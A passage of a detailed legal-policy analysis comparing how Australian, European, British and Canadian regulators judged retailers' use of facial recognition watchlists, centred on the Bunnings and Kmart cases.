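Kind accepted that the system was efficient and cost-effective. But DMAW Lawyers' *Bunnings, Biometrics and the APPs* reports that she described "wholesale and indiscriminate collection" from hundreds of thousands of people to find a fairly small number of others on a list. The people scanned included children, and hardly anyone scanned knew about it. If there were 300 people on the list and 300,000 shoppers, Bunnings would have scanned a thousand people for each one it was looking for. Kind concluded that the benefits to staff safety and crime prevention did not justify this.

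The Tribunal agreed that the system "involves a significant intrusion into the privacy of individuals". It then looked at what happened to the data, and found several features that limited the damage:

- The system kept unmatched faces for only a few milliseconds and then permanently deleted them.
- Its design and security arrangements made it unlikely that anyone would steal the information in a cyberattack or sell it on.
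- Nobody could rebuild a picture of a face from the biometric template. The parties agreed on a similar point about the data in memory, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, so the Tribunal did not have to settle a technical dispute about it.

The Tribunal found that the intrusion was not disproportionate to the benefit of a safer store, given these protections and how serious the violence was.

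The two decisions differ mostly because the Commissioner and the Tribunal treated different things as the harm. Fast deletion and good security protect people from later theft, resale or reuse of their data. They do little about Kind's objection, which was that a company had checked people against a list of suspected criminals without their knowledge. In her article she described this as covert and indiscriminate surveillance that undermines people's control over their own information. A shopper may reasonably care about that even if the system deletes her data at once.

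The Commissioner and the Tribunal also treated notice differently. Kind saw the lack of notice as one reason the scanning was disproportionate. The Tribunal treated the inadequate signs as a breach of a different duty, and the OAIC's case study lists only storage and security features as shaping the Tribunal's view. As a result, the regulator can require better signs but can't use the inadequate ones as grounds to stop the scanning.

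The two sides also valued the benefits differently. Bunnings' managing director, Mike Schneider, argued in 2024 that safety was not a matter of numbers, and that the system was justified "if we protect even one person from injury or trauma". Many people would sympathise, but this test would permit almost anything, including searching every customer's bag, because nearly any security measure might prevent one injury. The Tribunal did not adopt this test. It relied on records of a very serious problem with violence and organised theft, and weighed that problem against the intrusion.

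### What changed the result

The Tribunal and the Commissioner had partly different evidence. The Tribunal heard MacDonald, two store managers and the security experts, while the Commissioner had relied on her office's investigation. Further testimony about crime in the stores was unlikely to change much, because Bunnings had already given the OAIC many examples of violence and Kind had accepted that the crime was serious. But the joint expert report was new and directly relevant to alternatives, where Kind had pointed to measures that Bunnings already used. *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, an article in LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales Law Society, describes the Tribunal as keeping the Commissioner's framework but differing on the facts.

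Several law firms put more weight on the legal standard. Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* explains that Kind used the three factors to decide whether the collection was necessary, whereas the Tribunal used them to decide whether Bunnings could reasonably have believed that it was. Dowdle's *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia* says the Tribunal thought she had put too much emphasis on objective necessity and too little on the company's belief. The Tribunal said it had to decide whether the company's view was reasonably open to Bunnings, not whether it was more persuasive than hers, and found that it was reasonably open.

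The Tribunal's standard gives a retailer more room than the Commissioner's. Reasonable people can disagree, on the same facts, about whether facial recognition is necessary in a store. The Commissioner's own judgment would prevail under her approach, but the Tribunal's approach lets the retailer act on its judgment if a reasonable person could have reached it, even if the regulator has the better argument.

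The standard may not have decided this case, because the Tribunal's findings went further than "reasonably open". The Tribunal found that the software was effective, that no other measure could identify repeat offenders in the same way, and that the intrusion was not disproportionate. Since "necessary" was defined as more than helpful but less than essential, those findings might well have satisfied an objective test too.

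The definition of the problem looks more important, although we can't be sure how the Tribunal would have ruled with a different one. If it had defined the problem as all retail crime, Bunnings would have had to explain why it was reasonable to scan everyone to identify a minority of offenders, and to compare the software with guards, who can also respond to first-time offenders. Defining the problem as repeat offending by known people made both questions much easier for Bunnings to answer. The rest of the disagreement came from the weight the Tribunal gave to quick deletion. Kind also knew that deletion took four milliseconds, but didn't think this justified the system.

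The definition of the problem is also the part of the decision that other companies could most easily copy. Any retailer can define its problem narrowly to match what its software can do. A shop whose system detects only people who have abused staff at least twice could say that those people are its problem. But the company would have to prove that this narrow problem is serious in its own stores, and it could weigh only the benefit of solving that problem against the intrusion.

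### Belief without a written assessment

When a company collects the information, it must already believe that doing so is necessary. Results from 2021 can't by themselves show that it was reasonable to start scanning in 2018, when Bunnings had at most the two-month trial in one store to go on. Its evidence about how it had chosen the software therefore mattered. The Tribunal considered how Bunnings had assessed other options and the privacy risks, and looked at examples of the system in use. New Zealand's new biometrics code deals with the timing problem more directly by letting an organisation run a limited trial before it has to show that the collection is necessary.

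Bunnings had not written a formal assessment of the privacy risks before it began using facial recognition. According to the OAIC's findings, it had taken legal advice and trained six staff members, and the responsible manager had presented to senior management. It also had an internal document of minimum standards. The Tribunal held that these piecemeal steps did not meet the company's duty to have proper practices and systems, but it held that the belief behind the project was reasonable.

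These findings are compatible. Whether a belief is reasonable depends on the facts at the time, and a store can be dangerous even if nobody has documented the danger. The duty to assess risks concerns how the company made its decision. Still, the combination is uncomfortable for anyone who wants companies to think before they deploy. Bunnings could show in 2025, with lawyers and expert witnesses, that its choice had been defensible in 2018, and nobody could check its reasoning against a document from that year. A smaller retailer with no such records and less money for experts would find this harder, so it has a practical reason to do the assessment first.

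### Reactions, and no appeal

The campaign group Digital Rights Watch welcomed Kind's 2024 determination as a landmark that clearly set the rules for all businesses. In *OAIC Determination on Bunnings* (2024), the group called facial recognition dangerous and invasive. The Tribunal later removed the part of the ruling that most limited the technology's use. A few days after the Tribunal's decision, Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University warned that it might lead to widespread facial recognition in shops and other privately owned spaces. Privacy advocates also worried that shops would put customers on watchlists without being open about it or giving them a way to challenge their inclusion.

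Bunnings welcomed the outcome. Schneider said the Tribunal had recognised the need for "practical, common-sense steps" to keep people safe, and acknowledged that the company had not got everything right, including its signs and the information it gave customers. Law firms that advise businesses mostly told their clients not to treat the decision as general permission. Gadens said the decision depended heavily on the company's circumstances, and Gilbert + Tobin said much the same.

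How far the decision reaches depends on how unusual those circumstances are. Large buildings with several entrances are common, and so are shops that sell knives or tools. Squire Patton Boggs suggest open-air markets as a possible parallel, since they can cover many hectares, admit vehicles, and have stallholders who work with potential weapons. Vladimirova's worry therefore has some basis. But a clothes shop in a mall, with one entrance and little stock that could be used as a weapon, would have trouble making the same case even if its thefts were costly. A retailer must also still prove a record of serious repeat offending, which many shops could not do.

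The Commissioner said on 5 March 2026 that she had not appealed (Digital Policy Alert, *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision*). She stressed the facts particular to Bunnings: the repeat offenders, the size and layout of the stores, the tools on sale, and the protections built into the system. The OAIC has since said the decision confirms a "high bar" for facial recognition in Australia. This is the reading of a regulator that partly lost the case, but the Tribunal's reliance on those facts supports it.

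Some of Kind's original reasoning survives in the July 2026 guide. The OAIC says scanning everyone would not be proportionate for less serious activity that involves neither violence nor a pattern of misconduct. It also says a system might fail the test if it is only partly effective, or effective against only a narrow part of the conduct it targets. Bunnings' software passed even though it recognised only a small proportion of offenders, because the Tribunal thought the incidents it prevented were serious enough. A shop whose losses are mainly financial, and which rarely sees violence, would find it harder to justify a system with such limited coverage.

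## Kmart: scanning every shopper to stop refund fraud

Kmart's losses were mainly financial. It usually accepted change-of-mind returns without a receipt, so a person could take a kettle off the shelf, carry it to the returns counter and ask for a refund. Kmart used facial recognition against this kind of refund fraud in 28 stores between 22 June 2020 and 15 July 2022. On 26 August 2025 ([2025] AICmr 155), Kind found that Kmart had broken the law by collecting the sensitive information of everyone who came in. The determination was the first in Australia on a watchlist system meant mainly to save a shop money, and Kmart has asked the Tribunal to review it.

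### From the entrance to the returns counter

Kmart ran the software in one store for 13 months, then added 27 more stores between 27 July and 22 December 2021. The chain had between 214 and 303 stores in those years, so roughly one in ten used it. An outside supplier provided the software, which ran mostly on Kmart's own servers.

Suppose a woman returned a kettle without a receipt. When she entered, the system stored her picture and biometric template in what Kmart called the History Database, the store's record of recent visitors. At the returns counter, it photographed her again and compared her new template with those in the History Database and in the Enrolment Database, the watchlist that all 28 stores shared.

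The software did this for everybody who approached the counter. Kmart trained its staff to look at the result only if the customer asked for a refund and at least one of four warning signs was present. Two of the signs were having no proof of purchase and being on the watchlist, and the published determination leaves out the others. The employee could then open the camera footage of the woman entering the store, probably to check whether she already had the kettle with her, though the determination leaves out the purpose too. If she didn't seem to have it, the employee could refuse the refund.

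Kmart called this detecting fraud, but Kind thought staff were more likely "forming a suspicion" of it, because the method had serious limitations. The details are missing from the published version, but one obvious limitation is that a camera can't show whether there is a kettle at the bottom of a shopping bag.

A wrong suspicion could affect the customer's later visits. The employee could add her to the watchlist while reviewing the footage or straight afterwards, and Kmart's loss-prevention staff could add people at any time. Her entry would carry the label "known", with the store, the time, and her name if staff had it. The system would then alert staff when she next visited a participating store. Because being on the list counted as a warning sign, staff were also more likely to question her next refund, and could wrongly suspect her again.

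### A different system from Bunnings'

Kmart could not delete unmatched faces at once because it wanted evidence about customers it did not yet suspect. Bunnings wanted to recognise a few hundred known people at the door and did not need anyone else's face.

Kmart deleted those faces automatically after a set time, which it changed in April 2022. It told the OAIC that another period, presumably a shorter one, had been too brief to catch refund fraud. The published text gives neither period. Kmart argued that the brief storage limited the intrusion, and that nobody, including its staff, could open the stored data of a person who had not matched. Kind thought neither point affected whether Kmart had collected sensitive information.

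Kmart listed people who had tried to get a fraudulent refund, or whom it reasonably suspected of trying. Bunnings also listed people for refund fraud, so the two watchlists overlapped a little. Some people on Kmart's list had threatened or attacked staff, but that was not why they were listed. Kmart relied only on the unlawful activity exception, whereas Bunnings had also relied on the exception for serious threats. Kmart therefore had to justify the scanning as a response to fraud.

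### What the Commissioner accepted, and what she did not

Kind agreed with Kmart that refund fraud was unlawful activity, that the company had good reason to suspect it, and that refusing fraudulent refunds was an appropriate response. She also accepted that the manager who sponsored the trial, then the Head of Central Operations, had genuinely believed the scanning was necessary. The dispute was over whether that belief was reasonable, which Kind tested with the same questions about suitability, alternatives and proportionality as in the Bunnings case.

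Kind first had to decide what the scanning was supposed to be necessary for. Kmart described its "appropriate action" as steps that included checking whether the customer was on the watchlist and deciding whether to give the refund. She had used almost the same description in her preliminary view in February 2025 but now rejected it as circular. A shop can't check a face against a database of faces without collecting faces, so on that description the collection would always be necessary. She kept only the last step, working out whether a refund request was likely to be fraudulent.

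#### Suitability

Kind said the system was "partially suitable" at best. Kmart had described five techniques that people use to get refunds without acceptable proof of purchase, and she thought the system was suited to addressing three of them. Even for those three, Kmart had warned in its own staff guides that the method was unreliable in some circumstances, which she expected to be common among customers. She found no evidence that Kmart had considered these practical limits when it decided that the system was necessary.

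Kmart had planned to review the system after 12 months of continuous use. It said that lockdowns, masks and uneven use by stores had interfered, and that stores had used the system properly only in the three or four months before July 2022. Kind accepted that a company can reasonably believe a system is necessary before it has proof that it works. But Kmart expanded the system from one store to 28 before doing the review, although waiting would have done it little harm.

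Kmart recorded the refunds it had prevented, and Kind found that both their number and their value were small compared with the fraud Kmart estimated it was suffering, including during 2022. The records could overstate the system's success, because when staff refused a refund to someone on the watchlist they logged it as "prevented", even if the person was an honest customer without a receipt. They could also understate it, since some stores did not report their results and nobody could count the thieves who never tried because they knew about the system. Few can have known, as the staff guide told employees that "under no circumstances" should they tell customers about it.

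#### Alternatives

Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was reasonably practicable and equally effective. Kind agreed that practicality mattered but rejected the requirement of equal effectiveness. Shops protect their goods with several measures at once, she said, so it makes little sense to compare facial recognition with each of the others on its own. She suggested several:

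- Kmart could put the returns counter at or before the entrance, or make it face outwards, so that nobody passed the shelves on the way to it. Electronic tags would make it harder to carry stolen goods out and bring them back.
- It could normally refuse refunds without proof of purchase and photo identification, with exceptions for cheap items or when a senior employee approved.
- It could employ more loss-prevention staff, up to one in every store.

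Moving the counter is the neatest of these options, because it makes the fraud harder without identifying anyone. Asking for identification does collect personal information, but only from people who want a refund, and they know it is happening. The staffing suggestion is less convincing, because if the fraud losses were too small to justify scanning, they may also have been too small to pay for a specialist in each store.

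Kmart called facial recognition the "only practical means available". Its earlier method, which seems to have involved searching camera footage by hand, was slow, distracted staff and annoyed customers, some of whom became abusive. Kind accepted that the earlier method was less convenient but thought Kmart could still have used it for doubtful cases.

Her criticism of Kmart's planning is harder to answer, because the company had broken its own rules. Wesfarmers, which owns both Kmart and Bunnings, had minimum standards for facial recognition that required its companies to compare the technology with reasonable alternatives. The version Kmart gave the OAIC dates from September 2020, more than two months after the first store began scanning. Kmart's compliance checklists recorded that the previous loss-prevention team "did not hand over any assessments", and that an assessment would take place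 during a tender for cameras in early to mid-2022. Kind saw no evidence that this happened, nor any privacy impact assessment, and Kmart could offer only the experience of its senior managers.

### Weighing money against a face scan

Kmart had no count of the people it scanned. Kind estimated tens or even hundreds of thousands, but tens of thousands looks much too low. Every store ran the system for about seven months or more, so 100,000 visits in total would mean fewer than 20 a day per store. Even if regular customers made many of the visits, Kmart probably scanned well over 100,000 people.

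The Privacy Commissioner objected that Kmart had collected sensitive information from every shopper, whatever their age, behaviour or intentions, to find the far smaller group it suspected of refund fraud. She also listed the wider dangers of facial recognition, such as discrimination and commercial surveillance, and the effect on people Kmart had listed by mistake. She did not find that any particular customer had suffered these harms.

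To weigh the system's financial benefit, Kind compared the fraud it had prevented with Kmart's estimate of the fraud it was suffering. She also compared both with the company's revenue, which was A$9.2 billion in the 2020 financial year, and called the prevented fraud "minimal" beside it. She acknowledged that the results were available only afterwards, so they could not show what Kmart should have believed in 2020. But the company could have known from the start that the system addressed only some kinds of refund fraud, and did so unreliably.

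Comparing prevented fraud with estimated fraud is useful because it shows how much of the problem the system solved. Revenue is a poor measure because almost any single kind of theft is tiny compared with A$9.2 billion, and a small shop could scan its customers to prevent a loss that a large chain would have to tolerate. Profit would be fairer. A hypothetical chain with the same revenue and a 5% profit margin would earn A$460 million, so A$20 million of refund fraud would be 0.2% of its revenue but more than 4% of its profit. Kind mentions Kmart's profits in her conclusion, but the published reasons contain only revenue figures.

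Neither comparison accounts for how many people the shop scanned, but dividing the money saved by that number would. If a system had stopped A$100,000 of fraud and scanned 500,000 people, it would have saved 20 cents per person. This figure doesn't settle how much money justifies scanning one face, but most people would find it easier to judge than a percentage of turnover, and it doesn't depend on the size of the company.

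Nobody outside the case can do this calculation for Kmart, because most of the relevant figures are missing from the published determination.

| What Kind considered | What a reader can see |
|---|---|
| Kmart's revenue | A$9.2 billion in 2019–20, A$9.9 billion in 2020–21, A$9.6 billion in 2021–22 |
| People scanned | "Tens or even hundreds of thousands" |
| Value of refunds without proof of purchase, 2020 to 2022 | Redacted |
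| Share of those refunds that Kmart thought fraudulent | Redacted |
| Total losses of stock and money in 2020 | Redacted |
| Number and value of refunds prevented | Redacted, described as small |
| People on the watchlist in July 2022 | Redacted |
| How long Kmart kept unmatched faces | Redacted |

Some redactions are sensible, since details of how to fool a returns counter would help people commit fraud. The reason for keeping the total value of refunds prevented secret four years after the system stopped is less clear. Without that figure, readers must trust Kind's description of the amounts as small, and other retailers can't use the case to work out how much fraud would be enough to justify facial recognition. The unredacted text also gives no match threshold or false match rate, so readers can't tell from the ruling how often the software confused one shopper with another.

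### Kmart's answer

Kmart said it was disappointed. According to SBS's *Unlawful*, the company described the project as a limited trial and said it had chosen the 27 additional stores for their high levels of refund fraud. It also said it kept images only if they matched a person of interest and deleted all others. That last claim is accurate about the final outcome, but it omits that the system first stored every visitor's face for a period that is still not public.

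Kmart's main argument was about threats to staff. It said that threatening incidents related to refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025, while other threatening incidents rose by 28%. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* presented the increase as having happened without the facial recognition system. But Kmart had switched the system off in July 2022, two years before the period began, and had used it in only 28 stores.

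A better explanation for the figures is that Kmart began requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns on 1 August 2024. Its own manager told the OAIC that this change had led to a significant rise in aggressive and threatening behaviour. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of losing facial recognition, but they count against one of Kind's alternatives, stricter refund rules, which protect privacy but can expose the employees who enforce them to more aggression.

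Kind accepted that the change had affected staff, but replied that refusing a refund can cause a confrontation however the store reached that decision. Kmart's manager disagreed. She thought staff would be more confident with evidence on a screen, and customers less likely to become aggressive. Kind treated this as a convenience of the system, not as an action that required people's faces. That seems too dismissive, although Kmart had no figures from the 28 stores to show that the system had reduced threats.

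Rob Scott, the chief executive of Wesfarmers, told shareholders that threatening incidents at Kmart Group, the division that includes Kmart, had risen by 29% in a year, according to Ragtrader's *Kmart fields 29% lift in customer threats*. He called for a national conversation about using technology to keep "known violent offenders" out of shops. That purpose matches Bunnings' system, but it would not cover the part of Kmart's that stored everybody's face in case they later asked for a refund.

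### Would the findings survive the Bunnings decision?

Kmart's application to the Tribunal became public on 27 October 2025, when a lawyer mentioned it during the Bunnings hearing. Kmart planned to ask the Tribunal to decide the Bunnings case first, as Panichi (2025) reported in *Australia's Kmart appeals regulator's finding that its FRT use violated privacy laws*. In July 2026 the OAIC said hearings in Kmart's case were scheduled for early 2027. Kmart now has a precedent in which a retailer beat the Commissioner on consent, but the facts of its own case are much less favourable.

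The findings on notice will probably stand. From about October 2021, Kmart's entrance signs said that its security cameras included facial recognition. This was clearer than Bunnings' "may include", but the signs didn't explain what the system was for or what could happen to customers. The Tribunal had objected to the same omissions in Bunnings' signs. Before Kmart's signs went up, its first store had scanned people for about 15 months without any such notice. Kmart argued that it didn't have to notify unmatched customers because they were not reasonably identifiable, but that is hard to sustain after the Tribunal's ruling on Bunnings' unmatched faces.

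On consent, Kmart can't simply repeat the criticism that Kind judged necessity for herself in the Bunnings determination. In Kmart's case, she wrote that she was using the three factors to decide whether there were reasonable grounds for believing the collection was necessary. She also used the same definition of "necessary" that the Tribunal later adopted.

Kmart has a better argument about alternatives. The Tribunal let Bunnings define its problem narrowly and judged the alternatives by whether they would have worked equally well. Kmart could similarly define its problem as people taking goods from the shelves and returning them as their own. It could then argue that Kind was wrong to count fraud techniques the system was never meant to stop, and wrong to reject a comparison based on equal effectiveness. Bird & Bird's *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act* says a company needs evidence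 for its belief but need not prove that facial recognition was the only option.

Even on the narrow definition, Kmart's alternatives look stronger than the guards and ordinary cameras in the Bunnings case. An outward-facing returns counter doesn't have to recognise anyone, and Kmart itself adopted a receipt rule in 2024. The missing comparison of alternatives may matter less than Kind thought. Bunnings won on consent without the "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment that the Tribunal, as quoted by the OAIC, said it should have done. But Bunnings had detailed evidence of why other measures had failed, and Kmart will need something similar.

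Kmart's case is weakest on proportionality. The Tribunal excused the intrusion at Bunnings because the system held sensitive information "only momentarily" and then permanently deleted it, according to Inside Retail's *Tribunal partially overturns ruling on Bunnings privacy breach*. Kmart can't make that argument about its History Database. The Tribunal also gave great weight to violence, while Kmart relied on an exception about unlawful activity and described its purpose as stopping fraud. Kmart could still argue that refusing refunds is dangerous work and that the system's benefits include staff safety.

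The Tribunal might also treat the two databases differently. Kmart's shared watchlist resembled Bunnings' and could have worked without storing anyone else's face, because the software needs an unlisted person's template only during the comparison. Kind judged the two databases together as parts of one operation. If the Tribunal separated them, Kmart might successfully defend checking for known fraudsters but still lose on storing everyone else's faces. To defend the checks, it would have to show that its known fraudsters caused enough harm to justify scanning every customer. The Bunnings decision doesn't settle that question for a shop whose main complaint is lost money.

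## How European and Canadian regulators judged store watchlists

Bunnings and Kmart each had to persuade Australian decision-makers that they had good reason to scan everyone who walked in. In several other countries, a retailer may never get to make that argument, because the regulator first asks whether the retailer had each person's consent or a statute that specifically allowed the scanning. Without either, the scanning is illegal no matter how much crime it prevents.

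Such laws are rule-based. Australia's is balancing-based, because a company without consent can still win by showing it reasonably believed the scanning was necessary and proportionate. Most countries mix the two approaches, so a lot depends on how wide the statutory exceptions are.

| Case | Date | What the company needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket in the Netherlands | December 2020 | Explicit consent, or a security need of substantial public interest | Formal warning not to switch the system back on |
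| Mercadona, Spain | July 2021 | Explicit consent, or a statute permitting the scanning | Fine of €2.52 million, after a discount |
| Facewatch, Britain | March 2023 | A fair balance of interests, within a statutory exception for preventing crime | No action, after Facewatch made changes |
| Four Canadian Tire stores, British Columbia | April 2023 | Consent and a reasonable purpose | Three recommendations |
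| Metro, Quebec | February 2025 | Express consent | Ban before launch |
| Metro, Quebec | April 2026 | Proof of necessity, under a separate statute | Approval with conditions, but the 2025 ban still applies |

### Mercadona, and Bunnings under Spanish law

The supermarket chain Mercadona had about the narrowest watchlist of any retailer in these cases. According to Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*, the chain was looking for people under a restraining order for assaulting a store employee and people convicted over an incident in a shop. The company could therefore say it was enforcing court decisions. But to find them, it scanned everyone who entered 48 shops over several months, including children and its own staff.

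Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, fined Mercadona €3.15 million. The company paid €2.52 million because the agency gives a standard reduction for voluntary payment, according to MLex's *Mercadona pays EUR2.52 million fine for breaching GDPR in Spain* (2021). Mercadona also removed the system and ended the pilot, according to OECD's *Mercadona Fined for Unlawful Use of Facial Recognition AI in Stores* (2021).

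Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists seven articles in the Mercadona case. The most important for shops is Article 9, the ban on biometric identification. Mercadona did not have its shoppers' explicit consent, and no Spanish statute authorised supermarkets to identify them by their faces. A restraining order that keeps one man away from a shop does not give the shop the power to scan everyone else.

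If Bunnings had run its 2018 system in Spain, the AEPD would have agreed with Australia's Tribunal that the company was collecting sensitive data without consent. The Tribunal then considered exceptions, but the AEPD would have found none to consider. The security manager's evidence about violence, the experts' view that guards could not recognise hundreds of faces, and the four-millisecond deletion would have been irrelevant under Article 9, though they might at most have reduced the fine.

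Legal structure may not fully explain the different results, though. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British campaign group, reports that the AEPD also found Mercadona's scanning neither necessary nor proportionate. So Mercadona would probably have lost even if Spanish law had let shops use facial recognition against crime, and Bunnings, which listed people on mere suspicion, might well have lost there too. Mercadona might not have won in Australia either. Its watchlist was easier to defend than Bunnings', but the Tribunal relied heavily on Bunnings' huge stores and the dangerous tools on its shelves, and a supermarket would have had to show some comparable danger.

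Bunnings would have had another problem in Spain because it had no formal risk assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to assess the risks in writing before it starts high-risk processing. Mercadona had done an assessment, but the AEPD found it incomplete because it left out the risks to employees.

The AEPD has since enforced that duty against Aena, which runs Spain's airports and let passengers choose to board by face recognition. In November 2025 the AEPD fined the company €10,043,002 for not carrying out a valid assessment beforehand, TodoAlicante (2025) reported. That is about four times what Mercadona paid. Aena says that passengers gave informed and voluntary consent, and it plans to appeal. It cannot restart the system until it completes a lawful assessment, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). Even if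 a Spanish shop got every customer's consent, it would therefore still have to explain in advance why it needed face recognition.

### The Dutch warning and the nuclear power plant

Dutch law has a security exception, which gave the owner of a Dutch supermarket a possible defense for using facial recognition. Cameras at the entrance of the store, which the regulator did not name, compared everyone's face with those of people banned from stores. A match set off an internal alarm (PONT Data&Privacy, *The use of biometrics*, 2020). The system deleted other people's faces after a few seconds. The owner said it protected customers and staff and prevented shoplifting (EFDPO, *Dutch DPA issues Formal Warning to a Supermarket*, 2021).

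The store switched the system off in December 2019, after press coverage and pressure from the regulator, but wanted to use it again. A year later the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned the owner that turning it back on would break the law. Biometric Update's *Dutch grocer thinks loophole makes face biometrics legal in its store* suggests the managers may have believed they had found a gap in the rules.

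DAC Beachcroft's *“Walking bar codes”, Swedish Police and the use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) explains that Dutch shops need customers' explicit consent to use facial recognition unless it is necessary for authentication or security. The security exception sounds a little like the Australian test, but the Dutch authority applies it only to security that matters greatly to the public. It kept to this view in a 2024 guide that permits facial recognition at nuclear power plants but not in supermarkets, according to Biometric Update's *No facial recognition in supermarkets, says Dutch data watchdog*.

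Australia's Tribunal considered how well the software worked against Bunnings' repeat offenders and what else might have worked. The Dutch authority first considers what the company is protecting. Protecting a shop's stock and staff does not justify using the software, however well it works, so better figures on theft would not have helped the owner.

The owner also couldn't rely on consent. ComplyCloud's *Formal warning to supermarket about facial recognition* points out that walking into a store doesn't signal consent in the Netherlands, and the same is true in Australia.

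The authority's concerns went beyond one grocer, and it had already written to the whole sector through CBL, the supermarkets' trade association. According to Identity Week's *Netherlands warns supermarkets on facial recognition rules*, the authority's vice-president, Monique Verdier, said that a supermarket with face recognition could find out "with just the push of a button" how often someone came in and what they bought. The system at the warned store did much less, comparing faces with a list of banned people. Verdier was objecting to what such cameras could be used for once every shop had them.

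A rule addresses that concern more easily than weighing each store's evidence separately, because each store can say that it adds very little to a surveillance society. A rule also gives stores an answer sooner. Dutch grocers had theirs within a year, whereas Bunnings got its answer more than seven years after it turned the software on. Employees in the few stores with serious violence are worse off, since the rule doesn't take their situation into account.

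### Why Britain accepted a shared watchlist

British shops have the kind of exception that Mercadona lacked. The crime-prevention condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a company use biometric data without consent if the use is necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act, asking for consent would prejudice that purpose, and there are reasons of substantial public interest.

The British company Facewatch sells shops a facial recognition service with a shared watchlist. When staff at one subscriber add a suspected thief, other subscribers can receive an alert if that person enters their shops. Nearly 400 British shops were using the service by July 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*. Bunnings and Kmart shared lists only among their own stores, so a shopper whom Kmart wrongly listed could still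 shop undisturbed at another chain. An error on a shared list can affect her at other companies' shops, where nobody saw what she was supposed to have done. Pooling also lengthens the list, which increases false matches for everyone.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), visited Facewatch's sites, interviewed its staff and reviewed its documents. In February 2022 it told Facewatch that the company had failed to balance its own and its subscribers' interests against people's rights. The ICO found breaches on eight points, including transparency, how long Facewatch kept data, its use of biometric and criminal-offence data, and the protection of children. It also found that the company did not meet the crime-prevention condition. The letter that closed the case repeated these findings (ICO, 2023).

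Thirteen months after those findings, the ICO decided to take no action. It agreed that Facewatch and its customers had a legitimate interest in preventing crime and that the law provided "legal gateways" for using biometric data to do so. The faults were therefore in how Facewatch ran the system, which a company can fix, whereas in Spain the fault was that no legal gateway existed.

Bonner (2023), an ICO deputy commissioner, described some of the changes that satisfied the regulator. Facewatch would focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, and would keep people classed as vulnerable off the list. It also appointed a data protection officer. An ICO official told the New York Times that there would also be more signs and fewer alerts, and that subscribers would share the details of fewer offenders.

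Most of these changes help people who are on the watchlist or might be added to it. The system scans other customers' faces exactly as before, and only the extra signs affect them directly. Kind had objected mainly to that mass scanning at Bunnings, so Facewatch's improvements might not have satisfied her. The ICO reasonably counted a shorter, better-chosen list as a gain in proportionality. But the changes are hard to judge further because the ICO blacked out the list of steps in the copy of the letter it released under freedom of information law.

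Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO in July 2022 about the Southern Co-operative's use of Facewatch in 35 of its 200 shops, according to ITPro's *Southern co-operative faces legal complaint for facial recognition CCTV*. The group said that shop employees decided who went on the list, that no criminal threshold applied, and that Facewatch received no information from the police against which to check their judgement. The group also called it "deeply disappointing" that the ICO had responded to so many breaches only with advice.

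The group also said that the ICO's findings vindicated its complaint, but the ICO had sent its list of breaches five months before the complaint. The objection about thresholds is still strong. "Repeat offenders" sounds like people with convictions, but if a shop assistant's report is enough, a person can become a repeat offender without anyone testing either accusation. Mercadona's list had legal problems, but it didn't rely on untested accusations.

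Big Brother Watch's comparison with Spain, where the regulator fined a supermarket chain under the same GDPR, is weaker as a legal argument. The GDPR lets each country decide which public interests justify an exception, and Britain had legislated for crime prevention. The Spanish finding that scanning everybody was unnecessary is more useful to the critics, because the British exception also requires scanning to be necessary.

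There is little evidence of what shops gain. One customer told the New York Times that Facewatch had saved a retail operator with 23 stores £50,000 since 2020, or around £2,200 a store over some three years. That figure doesn't account for the cost of the service or for any assaults the system prevented, which might matter more.

Facewatch announced that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law and displayed the regulator's logo at a trade event. The ICO wrote in May 2023 that such statements were misleading, because it had judged only particular aspects of the service at one point in time. The company apologised and withdrew the claims. A line added to Bonner's post stated that the decision was "not a blanket approval of Facewatch", and the ICO could still reopen the case if anyone reported further incidents. A retailer that joins Facewatch still has to justify scanning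 its own customers.

### British Columbia: consent would not have been enough

British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC) investigated four Canadian Tire stores that had used facial recognition without anyone's approval. Its report, *Canadian Tire Associate Dealers' use of facial recognition technology*, explains how the office found them. The OIPC asked 13 of the province's largest retailers whether they used the technology. Twelve said no, and Canadian Tire referred the question to the 55 independent dealers who own its stores there, 12 of whom said yes.

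Each dealer had made the decision alone, without instructions from head office. Three of the four stores started in 2018 and the fourth in 2019, with up to seven cameras at the entrances. The stores shared a regional database of people allegedly involved in theft, vandalism, harassment or assault. When the software found a match, it sent managers and security staff pictures and notes on the earlier incident. Staff checked the match in person before acting, and escorted people with a record of violence out of the store. One store's returns desk also had a tool that called up pictures of customers entering, much as Kmart's system did.

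The stores said they wanted to prevent losses and protect staff and customers. Michael McEvoy, then the commissioner, found that the stores had neither the consent nor the reasonable purpose that the province's privacy law required.

A shop must meet both requirements, so it could lose even with signed consent forms from every visitor. This makes the law stricter than the GDPR's consent rule appears. McEvoy found the purpose unreasonable because the stores collected a great deal of very sensitive information, the software was unlikely to achieve much, and less intrusive options were available. He compared the practice to a greeter asking customers to press their fingers onto an inkpad so that the shop can look for alleged shoplifters. Most people would refuse, though the greeter would be more open about it than the stores were.

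His reasons resemble those Kind later gave in the Bunnings case. But the British Columbia test gives retailers less leeway than the Tribunal gave Bunnings, because it depends on what a reasonable person would think of the purpose rather than on what the company could reasonably have believed it needed.

The stores had removed the equipment and wiped their servers within weeks of hearing about the investigation, so there was little left to prohibit. McEvoy recommended that the stores set up proper privacy programmes. He also asked the provincial government to regulate the sale or installation of biometric technology and to make companies notify his office when they use it. In a news release from the OIPC (2023), he called it "ironic" that rules covered installers of old closed-circuit cameras but not installers of facial recognition.

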